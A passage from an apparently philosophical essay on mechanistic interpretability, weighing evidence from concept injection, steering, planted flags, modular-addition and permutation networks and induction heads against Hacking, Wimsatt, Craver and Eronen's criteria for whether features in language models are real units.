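Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found evidence that models can detect an injected vector almost regardless of its meaning. They repeated the injection experiment on large open models, which could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it. The models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name it correctly.

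Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection held up across many prompts, again without false alarms. It was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used concept vectors to learn something about the model, which is the kind of use Hacking had in mind. But the finding concerns detection, so it too would probably hold even if the vectors were mislabeled.

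Whether the model names a vector correctly depends on the vector's label. If the vector labeled as capitals stood for something unrelated, the model would answer "shouting" only by luck. Since the model could name many other concepts, frequent correct answers are good evidence that the vectors carry roughly the content Lindsey intended. The labels also have independent support because they come from a known difference between two prompts, not from another model's description.

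The match is only rough, though, and it takes some judgement to count the answer as correct, because the vector came from capital letters and the model spoke of loudness. A vector that combined several related things, or only partly overlapped with the model's own direction, could easily produce the same answer. Correct naming therefore supports the direction claim, including the claim about what the direction means, but not the unit claim.

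Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to meeting Hacking's demand. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. The model's next reply described the word as an accident. He then repeated the test but injected a vector for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared. This time, the model's next reply described the word as intended. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it intended an output.

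Here the vector is a tool for studying something else, and the experiment depends on the vector representing bread. A vector for butter, for example, should not have made "bread" seem intended. The most important control is therefore to inject a vector for another word, which would separate the effect of the vector's content from the effect of any disturbance.

The conclusion about the model is less secure than the tool, just as one can be confident in an electron gun and still dispute what an experiment with it shows. The injected vector might have had the same effect as an earlier mention of bread in the conversation, so that the word no longer seemed out of place. If so, the vector still carries the content "bread", but the model isn't using a record of its intentions.

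### Boosted latents and self-correction

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents in a similar way. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday tasks and mathematical procedures while they boosted a latent unrelated to the question. They set the boost so that the model's first attempt at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100.

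In one case, they asked the model how to calculate a probability while boosting a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started again with a mostly relevant explanation. It restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of all steered answers the last attempt was better than the first. It never restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. In four smaller models, fewer than 1% of steered answers were successfully corrected.

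A control experiment suggests that the model needs only to read what it has written to correct itself, so its corrections aren't necessarily evidence that it monitors its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic text that the steered model had written and gave it to the same model, unsteered, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the matching test, the steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

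They think the model's behavior after a correction is harder to explain. With steering still on, the text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5 for relevance. Its text scored 30.4 when they instead gave it an equally long relevant passage to continue from, and 8.7 with no such passage. So a relevant passage accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. Some of the rest could come from selection, because they included only answers in which the correction had worked but didn't filter the continuations from a relevant passage in a similar way.

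The experiment assumes very little about the latents. Boosting a latent has to move the text away from the question, and the researchers confirmed this by setting each boost according to its measured effect. The labels matter a little, because the researchers used them to exclude abstract latents and the grading model took each latent's topic into account. But if the latent labeled as body positions were really about furniture, boosting it would still have moved the answer off topic, and the steered model could still have corrected the answer.

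Two details confirm that it doesn't matter whether the latents are units. The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B was trained on layer 50, but the researchers added its directions at layer 33, where they seemed to work better. A direction could be a good unit at one layer without being one at another. When the researchers replaced the latents with contrastive vectors made from Wikipedia text, the rate of successful corrections was 3.6%, almost the same as with the latents.

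That replacement makes the finding about the model more convincing, because the finding no longer depends on anything specific to SAEs. It also weakens the case for the latents, because another way of disturbing the model worked just as well.

Another experiment in the same study gives more evidence about particular latents. The researchers found 26 latents that responded differently to relevant and irrelevant answers, and set them to zero while steering the model. Fresh starts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. On 20 new questions, ablating the 26 latents again reduced successful corrections, by 30% to 45%.

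This is good evidence that the model relies on something in those 26 directions when it corrects itself under steering. McKenzie and colleagues first called the latents "off-topic detectors", but about half were more active on relevant text, and some looked more like markers of how a text is organised. They now call the latents "self-correction-associated latents", which describes the measured effect and leaves open what each latent does.

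## Both tests on networks whose units are known or disputed

Nobody can check whether the two tests are right about an ordinary language model, because nobody has a list of its units. Researchers can instead try the tests on a network they have deliberately put units into, or on a small network trained on a task so simple that they can hope to explain every weight.

### Flags planted in a language model

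In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) planted units in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3,072 numbers in each activation. They reserved 16 of those numbers as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each flag was supposed to be high when writing the answer required the flag's topic, and zero otherwise.

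At first they wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer while the model learned to predict text about these topics. Then they stopped supplying the values and penalized any difference between the model's own values and the correct ones. By the end, the model set the flags itself, reliably from about the fifth layer onwards, and predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

Overwriting the flags changed what the model wrote. When asked for a funny story with the flags for animals and dogs on, it wrote about a mischievous dog named Rover. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With animals, dogs and programming all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code.

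The model might still have kept its old representations of these topics as a backup. To check, Ye and Cui compared probes trained on the original model's whole activation with probes trained on the 3,056 numbers that were not flags. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.7% for cats and from 97.5% to 93.2% for programming. For finance, which had no flag, it fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Some of the information about the planted topics had apparently moved into the flags.

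Ye and Cui had expected the model to ignore the flags, since it had ample capacity to keep using its own representations. Its reliance on the flags is less surprising than they suggest, because early in training the model received correct flags without having to compute them, and using them was an easy way to predict the text. Ye and Cui also illustrate the steering with examples rather than success rates.

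Even so, this is unusually good evidence for the use claim, because the experimenters knew what each flag meant before they steered with it. The unit claim is doubtful even here, because a probe could detect programming from the rest of the activation with 93% accuracy. An auditor who set the programming flag to zero therefore could not conclude that the model no longer represented programming, even though she would know exactly where the flag had been placed.

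### Networks built from a known algorithm

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can run a discovery method on the transformer and compare the result with the program. But the compiler gives each variable its own directions, which makes compiled networks much tidier than trained ones. A method that works on compiled networks may fail when directions overlap.

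InterpBench, a benchmark that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, uses trained networks instead. During training, the researchers swapped internal values between runs and penalised the network when its output differed from what the intended algorithm predicts. They also penalised it when parts outside the intended circuit affected the output.

These networks are useful for comparing discovery methods, but less useful for deciding whether patching is a good test of what is real. The designers used patching to define the right answer, so the intended units pass by construction. Other units may pass too, since Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations that passed every patching test on their XOR networks.

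The clearest recovery figures for SAEs come from the artificial data described earlier. Song and colleagues' SAEs found the true directions in that data almost perfectly, but they had twice as many latents as there were directions. Someone who picked a latent at random so had at most an even chance of getting the best match for a true direction. Researchers studying a language model are usually in this position, because they start from a latent and don't know how many units there are to find.

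### Modular addition

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours and worked out the algorithm it learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) restates the algorithm.

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole-number frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It combines the values for a and b into the cosine and sine for a + b. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

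Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

If c is correct, every cosine in the sum is 1, so the correct answer always has the highest score.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.9985. If the network also uses k = 40, the correct answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by three, score 1.91. The second frequency makes the margin almost sixty times larger.

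Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies, so finding frequencies in a network's weights means little unless a few are enough to describe the weights. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks without attention, using four random seeds. A few frequencies accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the input and output weights. With those frequencies removed, the average loss was 5.95, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating every answer as equally likely.

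Other evidence comes from the activations, the output scores and the course of training. Networks like these first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly. Measurements of the frequencies show steady progress before that happens. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the original network, part of an online collection that grades published claims, gives the explanation the top grade and considers alternatives effectively excluded.

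That grade is too generous, because researchers have disagreed about how the network gets from two numbers on a circle to their sum. Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that networks learn two different methods, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. If the angles of a and b are θ and φ, the Clock finds the combined angle by multiplying:

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ.

The Pizza adds the two points on the circle instead. The horizontal coordinate of the result is

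cos θ + cos φ = 2 cos((θ − φ)/2) cos((θ + φ)/2),

and the vertical coordinate has the same form, with a sine in place of the last cosine. This gives a point along half the combined angle, from which later steps can work out the sum. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, the result is at the centre and says nothing about their sum, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

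A network that uses the Pizza should therefore respond more strongly when a and b are close together on the circle, and one that uses the Clock should not. Zhong and colleagues used measures based on such differences and concluded that transformers with ordinary attention could learn the Clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each type from Zhong's group and found the two nearly identical. They examined all neurons with the same frequency together, instead of one at a time. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza predicts. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

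They explain this by a simple property of the neurons. Each one receives approximately cos(θ + s) + cos(φ + s), where s is a constant that differs between neurons. This equals

cos s (cos θ + cos φ) − sin s (sin θ + sin φ).

For any value of s, the neuron's input depends only on the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of the Pizza's point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. However, they found a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers in separate slots. The neurons in those networks keep the two angles separate.

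*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the networks have in common as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency roughly locates the answer, and the frequencies together identify it.

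The frequencies have survived the dispute, since every account includes them, but the original explanation of the step in between has held up less well. Removing a frequency damages the network whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, so the ablations could not distinguish the two methods. Researchers distinguished them with a measurement that gives different results for each.

The frequencies now also have mathematical support. Wimsatt counted derivation as one of the ways to reach a result, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the frequencies from the training process. The paper proves that training drives each neuron of a two-layer network to a single frequency from almost any random starting point. It also predicts a characteristic flaw in the scores. Apart from a constant, the correct answer a + b should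 score 2, while 2a and 2b should each score 1. When the network adds 3 and 5, its next choices after 8 should therefore be 6 and 10.

The proof assumes neurons that square their input, training on every possible sum, and a simplified loss, so it doesn't apply directly to Nanda's transformer. But it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a trained network, so it is more independent of the other evidence than another measurement would be.

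### Induction heads

The attention heads that continue repeated sequences are probably the best-supported mechanism in ordinary language models. The mechanism needs two heads, and the second uses information that the first has recorded.

Researchers at Anthropic worked out this mechanism in 2021 from the weights of small two-layer models. Induction heads can also be found by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads attend, from each repeated token, to the token that followed it the first time. Because the sequence is random, ordinary associations between words could not produce this pattern. This test measures attention without examining the weights, and weight analysis requires no text, so the two methods share few possible sources of error.

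In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed more than thirty models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. At the same time, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads to form an induction head, showed no such sudden improvement.

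This could have been a coincidence, since many things change early in training. Olsson's group therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform the function of both heads. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and in larger models it came earlier. The group had used its knowledge of the mechanism to change when a different ability appeared, which is close to what Hacking asks for. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads also removed most of the in-context learning.

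Certain heads very likely continue repeated sequences in the way described. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but this claim is much less well supported because their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

Later work has made that broader claim less plausible. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 language models with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Their ablations suggested that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

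They also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. "Induction head" may therefore describe a temporary role rather than a permanent type of head. This makes the unit claim harder to assess than the use claim. Engineers gave each head exact boundaries, but the mechanism may be only part of what a head does, and it may be spread across several heads.

### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

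Clock arithmetic is an example of a *group*, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs, with a way to undo each one. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, called S₅. Multiplying two reorderings means carrying out the first and then the second, and unlike in addition, their order can change the result.

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer to do this. They explained the result with *representations*, which here means something different from its usual meaning in this field. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices mirrors multiplying elements:

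ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

An *irreducible* representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. The simplest useful example for S₅ is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to reorderings made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses matrices with four rows and four columns. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

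tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when the product inside the brackets is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab. In clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations, and this becomes the cosine formula given earlier.

The evidence was good by the standards of the field. In the main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the output scores and almost all of that in the input weights. Only about 11% of the variation in the neurons for the standard representation corresponded to the product ab, but removing this part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Replacing the relevant neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

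In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network but found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation. They argued that each neuron instead sorts the reorderings into a few classes, called *cosets*, and checks whether two classes match.

Suppose a neuron detects whether the combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5, and the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the value of the place where the first reordering puts object 1. It then subtracts the value of the place whose contents the second reordering moves to place 5. If the total is zero, the two places are the same, so object 1 ends up in place 5.

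If the first reordering moves object 1 to place 2 and the second moves the contents of place 4 to place 5, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron fires and rules out every answer that puts object 1 in place 5. A neuron outputs nothing when its total is negative, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to cover those cases. Twenty-five of these checks, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any reordering.

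Almost every neuron in the 228 networks that Stander and colleagues trained was nearly constant on cosets. Deleting the other neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅. Stander and colleagues also pointed out that a network built from cosets would show much of the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found, because functions that are constant on cosets tend to involve only a few irreducible representations.

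Each group therefore had an algorithm that could do the task, a pattern in the weights that fitted it, and successful ablations.

### How later work tried to settle it

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both patterns were present and that neither account explained how the neurons worked together.

A smaller group makes their explanation easier to picture. Each way of reordering three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which moves its corners onto one another. For S₅, the standard representation does the same with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's input from one reordering x has the form

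bᵀρ(x)a,

where b is one of these points and a is a fixed vector. Because ρ(x) only moves the points onto one another, this input can take just five values, each shared by 24 of the 120 reorderings. Those sets of 24 are cosets, and the input is also a combination of entries of the matrix ρ(x). So each earlier group had correctly described one property of the same neurons.

The combined account also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so their circuits need 5² = 25 and 10² = 100 neurons.

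To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly, and calculated how far the real network could differ from it. For example, if the idealised network scores the right answer at least 10 points above every wrong one, and this gap can shrink by at most 6 points in the real network, the real network must also be right.

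This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of their 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, even though they were accurate. Many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of points.

A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weak evidence against cosets as a complete explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn someone else's informal account into a proof, and they concede that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

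### A wrong explanation that passes

Stander and colleagues had also tested their account with interventions, and every result matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets in that group are single elements and the whole group, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 runs for each task.

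| Intervention | Reordering five objects | Adding on a 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise averaging 1 to the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Let neurons output the size of a negative total instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

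The last change also reduced the loss in both cases, which Stander and colleagues had considered a strange effect that only their account explained.

The interventions all test features that several algorithms share, such as dependence on whether two contributions cancel, so a researcher who believed that the clock network used cosets would have seen every prediction come true. A better test would replace one reordering's contribution to a neuron with the contribution of another reordering from the same coset. The coset account predicts almost no change, while the original matrix account makes no such prediction.

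The comparison can be read more charitably. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds what it calls approximate cosets in networks that do modular addition, meaning roughly that a neuron responds similarly to numbers close together on its circle. If so, the interventions may have detected something that both kinds of network have, though they still would not have been evidence for exact cosets.

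A combination of the two accounts now mostly resolves the dispute, at least for the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain. A theorem by He and colleagues applies to any finite group and predicts both that each neuron uses one irreducible representation (and its mirror image, if different) and that its input has the form bᵀρ(x)a. It doesn't predict that b will be one of a few evenly spaced points, so that claim still rests on measurements. Roughly half of the S₅ networks still lack a full explanation.

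*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes the representations a network learns as something researchers cannot yet predict and discover only after training. Chughtai and colleagues found that the learned representations varied across 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. This variation limits what agreement between separately trained models can show. The standard representation can be a real part of one network and absent from another, so its absence from the second is no evidence against it in the first. The case of two SAEs trained on one network is different, because both describe the same activations.

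### Comparison with an SAE latent

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* rank SAE features well below modular addition and induction heads, partly because the features may be properties of the dictionary rather than the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs. Researchers who study modular addition know exactly what the network should compute and can test every input, but nobody has an equivalent description of what a language model should do with the concept of a bridge.

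Still, the small networks make it easier to see what evidence is missing for a typical latent. No second method can find its boundaries without assuming sparsity, and researchers rarely design an experiment whose prediction would fail if those boundaries were wrong.

| Case | Independent evidence | Interventions that worked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flags | The designers chose each flag's place and meaning; probes suggest that information moved there | Overwriting the flags changed the topic of the text | How often steering works, and how much the model still relies on its older representations |
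| Modular addition | Weights, activations, output scores, training history and a proof for a simplified network | Removing a few frequencies destroyed performance | How the intermediate step varies between architectures |
| Induction heads | Weights, behaviour on random sequences and timing during training | Changing the architecture changed when in-context learning appeared; deleting the heads in small models reduced it | How much they contribute in large models, and whether single heads are the right units |
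| Multiplying permutations | Matrix structure and cosets in the same neurons, accuracy proofs and a theorem for a simplified network | Ablations supported both original accounts; other interventions also fitted a network without cosets | How the networks that don't fit the combined account work |
| Typical SAE latent | Other seeds often find it if it fires frequently; most other checks share its assumptions | Steering sometimes produces the labelled topic | Whether the model relies on it in ordinary use, and whether it is one unit, several or part of one |

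## What passing both tests would license

To see what passing both tests would let us conclude, suppose a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge had nearly ideal evidence behind it. SAEs with different seeds and designs all contain it. Analyzing the weights without a sparsity penalty picks out the same direction. Steering along that direction at moderate strength makes the model talk about the bridge and changes little else. Few if any latents in a language model have evidence this good.

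### What each test adds to the other

Agreement between methods can narrow down which direction is the right one, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Steering along a direction shows that later layers respond to it, but many neighbouring directions would also work.

Steering can also count as one more way of detecting the latent. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) describes Hacking's criterion as related to his own but narrower, because experimental manipulation is only one way of accessing a thing, alongside measurement, observation and derivation. In *Robustness and Reality*, Markus Eronen thinks a new kind of access probably strengthens a case more than another method of the same kind. If so, a successful steering test supports the latent more than finding it again with another random seed would.

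This holds only if nobody chose the direction for its steering effect. Wimsatt gives an example from intelligence testing, where the designers of new tests used agreement with older tests to decide which questions to include. The new tests then agreed with the old ones even when they had no questions in common, so the agreement did little to validate either. A researcher who searches for the direction that best steers a model towards bridges, and then reports that it steers towards bridges, makes the same mistake.

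Suppose a real unit passes a steering test 80% of the time and any other direction passes 5% of the time. If a researcher takes a direction from an SAE and gives it a 0.2 probability of being a unit, a pass raises this to 0.8. But if she instead tries 20 directions, none of them a unit, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. A search by gradient descent considers far more than 20 directions, so good steering by the direction it selects is hardly evidence that the direction is a unit.

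How latents were selected therefore affects how much evidence a published result provides. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by the forum posts that activated them, so the matching steering effect was mostly independent evidence. Arad and colleagues selected latents for their effect on the output, so independent evidence for those latents would have to come from elsewhere, such as the texts that activate them.

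A researcher who has selected a direction for one effect can still test it on another. If she chose it because it makes the model write "bridge", and it represents the concept, it should also make the model write "pont" when answering in French.

### Craver's criteria for real components

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, combined the two tests in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He wanted to distinguish the real components of a mechanism from fictions and arbitrary groupings, and gave four criteria:

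1. The component has a stable cluster of properties.
2. Scientists can detect it with several devices that work by different causes and rely on different theories.
3. Scientists can use it to intervene on other parts of the mechanism.
4. It is plausible in the circumstances. It should not appear only in contrived laboratory conditions or diseased tissue, unless those conditions are what the scientist wants to explain.

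The second and third criteria come from Wimsatt and Hacking. The fourth, which Craver calls physiological plausibility for living mechanisms, is new. An electrode can make a nerve cell fire faster than it ever does in a healthy animal. If a muscle then twitches, the cell is connected to the muscle, but the animal may never use that connection at that rate.

For a network, the equivalent of healthy conditions is the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce. If the bridge latent never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, an experimenter should keep it between 0 and 8. Anthropic's demonstration used ten times the maximum, which here would be 80. The experimenter should also avoid combinations of activations that never occur together, even if each is normal by itself. She can stay close to normal by patching in activations from a real text that differs from the original only in naming the Sydney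 Harbour Bridge.

A researcher also has to intervene while the model is doing what she wants to explain. If she wants to know how it answers questions about the Golden Gate Bridge, she should intervene while it answers them. Making it mention the bridge in a soup recipe doesn't test how it answers those questions.

Which activations count as normal depends on the question. Attackers write strange prompts to get chat models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. The activations these prompts produce are rare in everyday use, but they are the relevant ones for studying the attacks.

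Craver's first criterion is useful for finding boundaries. For example, the merged latent that is part San Francisco and part suspension bridges can be tested on texts that involve only one of the topics, such as texts about restaurants in San Francisco and texts about the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol. If the latent fires on both, but steering along one component of it changes only answers about the city and steering along the rest changes only answers about bridges, then its properties clustered because the topics appear together in text, not because the model has one part for them.

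A latent that met all four criteria would have stronger evidence behind it than any in the SAE literature so far, but philosophers still disagree about what that evidence would establish.

### Wimsatt: robustness as a criterion of reality

Wimsatt wants what he calls a local criterion for the real, the kind scientists use every day to decide whether a result is an artefact. He expects people to do better with it than without it, but he doesn't expect it to give them certainty.

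He bases his choice of robustness on what we mean by an object. An object has many properties, and measuring them usually takes different tests, so anything we think of as an object can in principle be detected in several ways. He finds the same idea implicit in seventeenth-century philosophy. Descartes and others held that shape and size were really in objects, while colour and taste arose from how objects affect us. The properties they placed in objects were the ones that more than one sense can detect. For example, we can see or feel the shape of a coin, but only see its colour.

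Robustness comes in degrees, because methods vary in number and in how independent they are. Wimsatt later accepted that this commits him to degrees of reality as well. This has some appeal for latents, because about 38% of those in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs were neither stable nor unstable, and on Wimsatt's view nobody has to decide which of them are real.

Wimsatt also applies the criterion to ways of organising a whole system. Some systems have *levels*, in which the wholes at one level are the parts of the next, as atoms make up molecules. Others are better described from several *perspectives*, each covering only some of the causal connections, as an electrician's plan and a plumber's plan of the same house do. In a *causal thicket*, the connections are so dense that neither kind of description works well. Wimsatt thinks much of what psychologists and social scientists study is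 a thicket, or a mixture of all three.

A language model could easily be a mixture too. Its induction heads might be well-defined parts, while whatever it uses to recognise irony might have no clean boundaries between parts. Methods that disagreed about which parts were involved in irony could then all be working correctly.

The difficulty with degrees of reality is that they seem to depend on us. If someone invents a new kind of probe and it finds the bridge latent, the latent becomes more robust although nothing in the model has changed. It would be odd to say the latent had also become more real.

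### Eronen: robustness as justification

Eronen avoids this problem by treating robustness as a reason for belief. On his definition, something is robust for a scientific community at a given time insofar as the community can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or explain things with it, in a variety of independent ways. Greater robustness gives us more justification for believing that the thing is real, but does not make it more real.

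His example comes from the 1960s, when Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from single nerve cells in the retinas of cats. Among hundreds of cells, they found three whose firing increased steadily with the brightness of the light, and called them luminance units. Nobody had seen such cells with any other method, and no theory predicted them. Barlow and Levick thought it risky to conclude that they had found a distinct type of cell.

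Much later, other researchers discovered cells in the mammalian retina that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and respond to light even when experimenters block all signals from the rods and cones. These cells make up about 1% to 3% of the retinal cells that send signals to the brain, and Eronen thinks it very likely that the luminance units were cells of this type. Researchers can now stain them, record from them and study animals that lack the relevant genes. Researchers also use the cells to explain how the body clock follows daylight. Although the cells existed in 1969, nobody then had enough evidence to justify believing in them.

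A latent that appears in only one of nine SAEs is in much the same position as the luminance units were. We should suspend judgment about whether it is a unit of the model. Eronen treats robustness as sufficient but not necessary for justified belief, so a lack of robustness doesn't show that the latent isn't a unit.

In *Robust Realism for the Life Sciences*, Eronen develops this into a version of entity realism that does not depend on manipulation. He argues that biologists in the late nineteenth century were justified in believing in the tiny spines on some retinal cells, though they had no clear idea what the spines did or how to modify them. Scientists also don't need a full theory of every method. Golgi's stain, which blackens a few nerve cells and leaves the rest clear, is more than 130 years old, and how it works still has no accepted explanation. This is encouraging for SAEs, because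 nobody fully understands why training produces the latents it does. But people who use Golgi's stain at least know that it works differently from an electron microscope, and it is harder to say that two SAEs work differently from each other.

When we apply Eronen's account to networks, it is unclear what the evidence is evidence for. A nerve cell has a membrane, so researchers can use a stain and an electrode to find the same boundary. Eronen deliberately left "definable in several ways" out of his definition of robustness, because biologists' various definitions of a gene pick out different things and so don't support one another. The same may be true of methods for finding features. If one researcher defines the bridge feature as whatever helps to rebuild activations sparsely, and another defines it as whatever best separates labelled texts, they may have found two different things.

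In reply to a related objection, he argues that when independent techniques repeatedly pick up the same pattern, we need no further theory to know that they are measuring the same thing. This is convincing for a spine with a detailed shape, but less so for two directions 46 degrees apart, which was close enough to count as a match in several of the SAE studies.

### The no-miracles argument for networks

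*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the boldest realist argument, applying Putnam's no-miracles argument twice.

They begin by comparing the network itself to a scientific theory, since both compress data and predict new cases. The network predicts so well, they argue, that it would be a miracle if its internal representations and computations did not roughly correspond to things and regularities in the world. They conclude that a successful network contains an *ur-explanation*, their name for the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned.

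They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations. It would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation", and that the ur-explanation is unique.

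Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their three-part test for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. It must also be possible to patch the information into an activation that lacks it and make the model process the input as if it had the property. Probing can test the first condition, ablation the second and patching the third, so an explanation that meets all three has passed something like both Wimsatt's test and Hacking's.

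Requiring an explanation to fit every layer is better than requiring it to fit only the output, because many different algorithms can produce the same output. But the argument has weaknesses at both stages.

A system can predict the world well without having a part for each thing it predicts. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the pressure, temperature and wind in each. It can forecast a hurricane's path even though none of its variables stands for a hurricane, because the values in the boxes together track the storm. Similarly, a language model's success is good evidence that its computations track something in the world, but not that it has a separate part for the Golden Gate Bridge.

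The argument about explanations depends on how many wrong ones would also succeed. Suppose the correct explanation would pass every test with probability 0.95, a wrong one would pass with probability 0.05, and one candidate in a thousand is correct. An explanation that passes then has less than a 2% chance of being correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that earlier versions of the no-miracles argument ignored base rates, and they cite a formal version that accounts for them. But applying that version to a network would require estimating how many rival explanations could pass, and Méloux and colleagues often found dozens in tiny XOR networks.

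Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert that the ur-explanation is unique but offer little argument for it. Their own example of a faithful explanation is Nanda's account of modular addition, and researchers have since revised its intermediate step. The no-miracles argument led to the right conclusion about the frequencies, which every later account shares, but to too much confidence in the rest of Nanda's account.

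They also endorse researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. This could be reconciled with uniqueness if there is a single explanation at full precision and many good approximations to it. But they point out that an explanation at full precision would capture a lot of noise, and the features people talk about belong to the approximations.

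### Why features are not like electrons

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. The comparison is misleading because physicists could once reasonably doubt that electrons existed, but nobody doubts that a direction exists.

A researcher who posits a feature is proposing one way of dividing an activation into parts rather than another.

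Two divisions can describe the same activations perfectly. For example,

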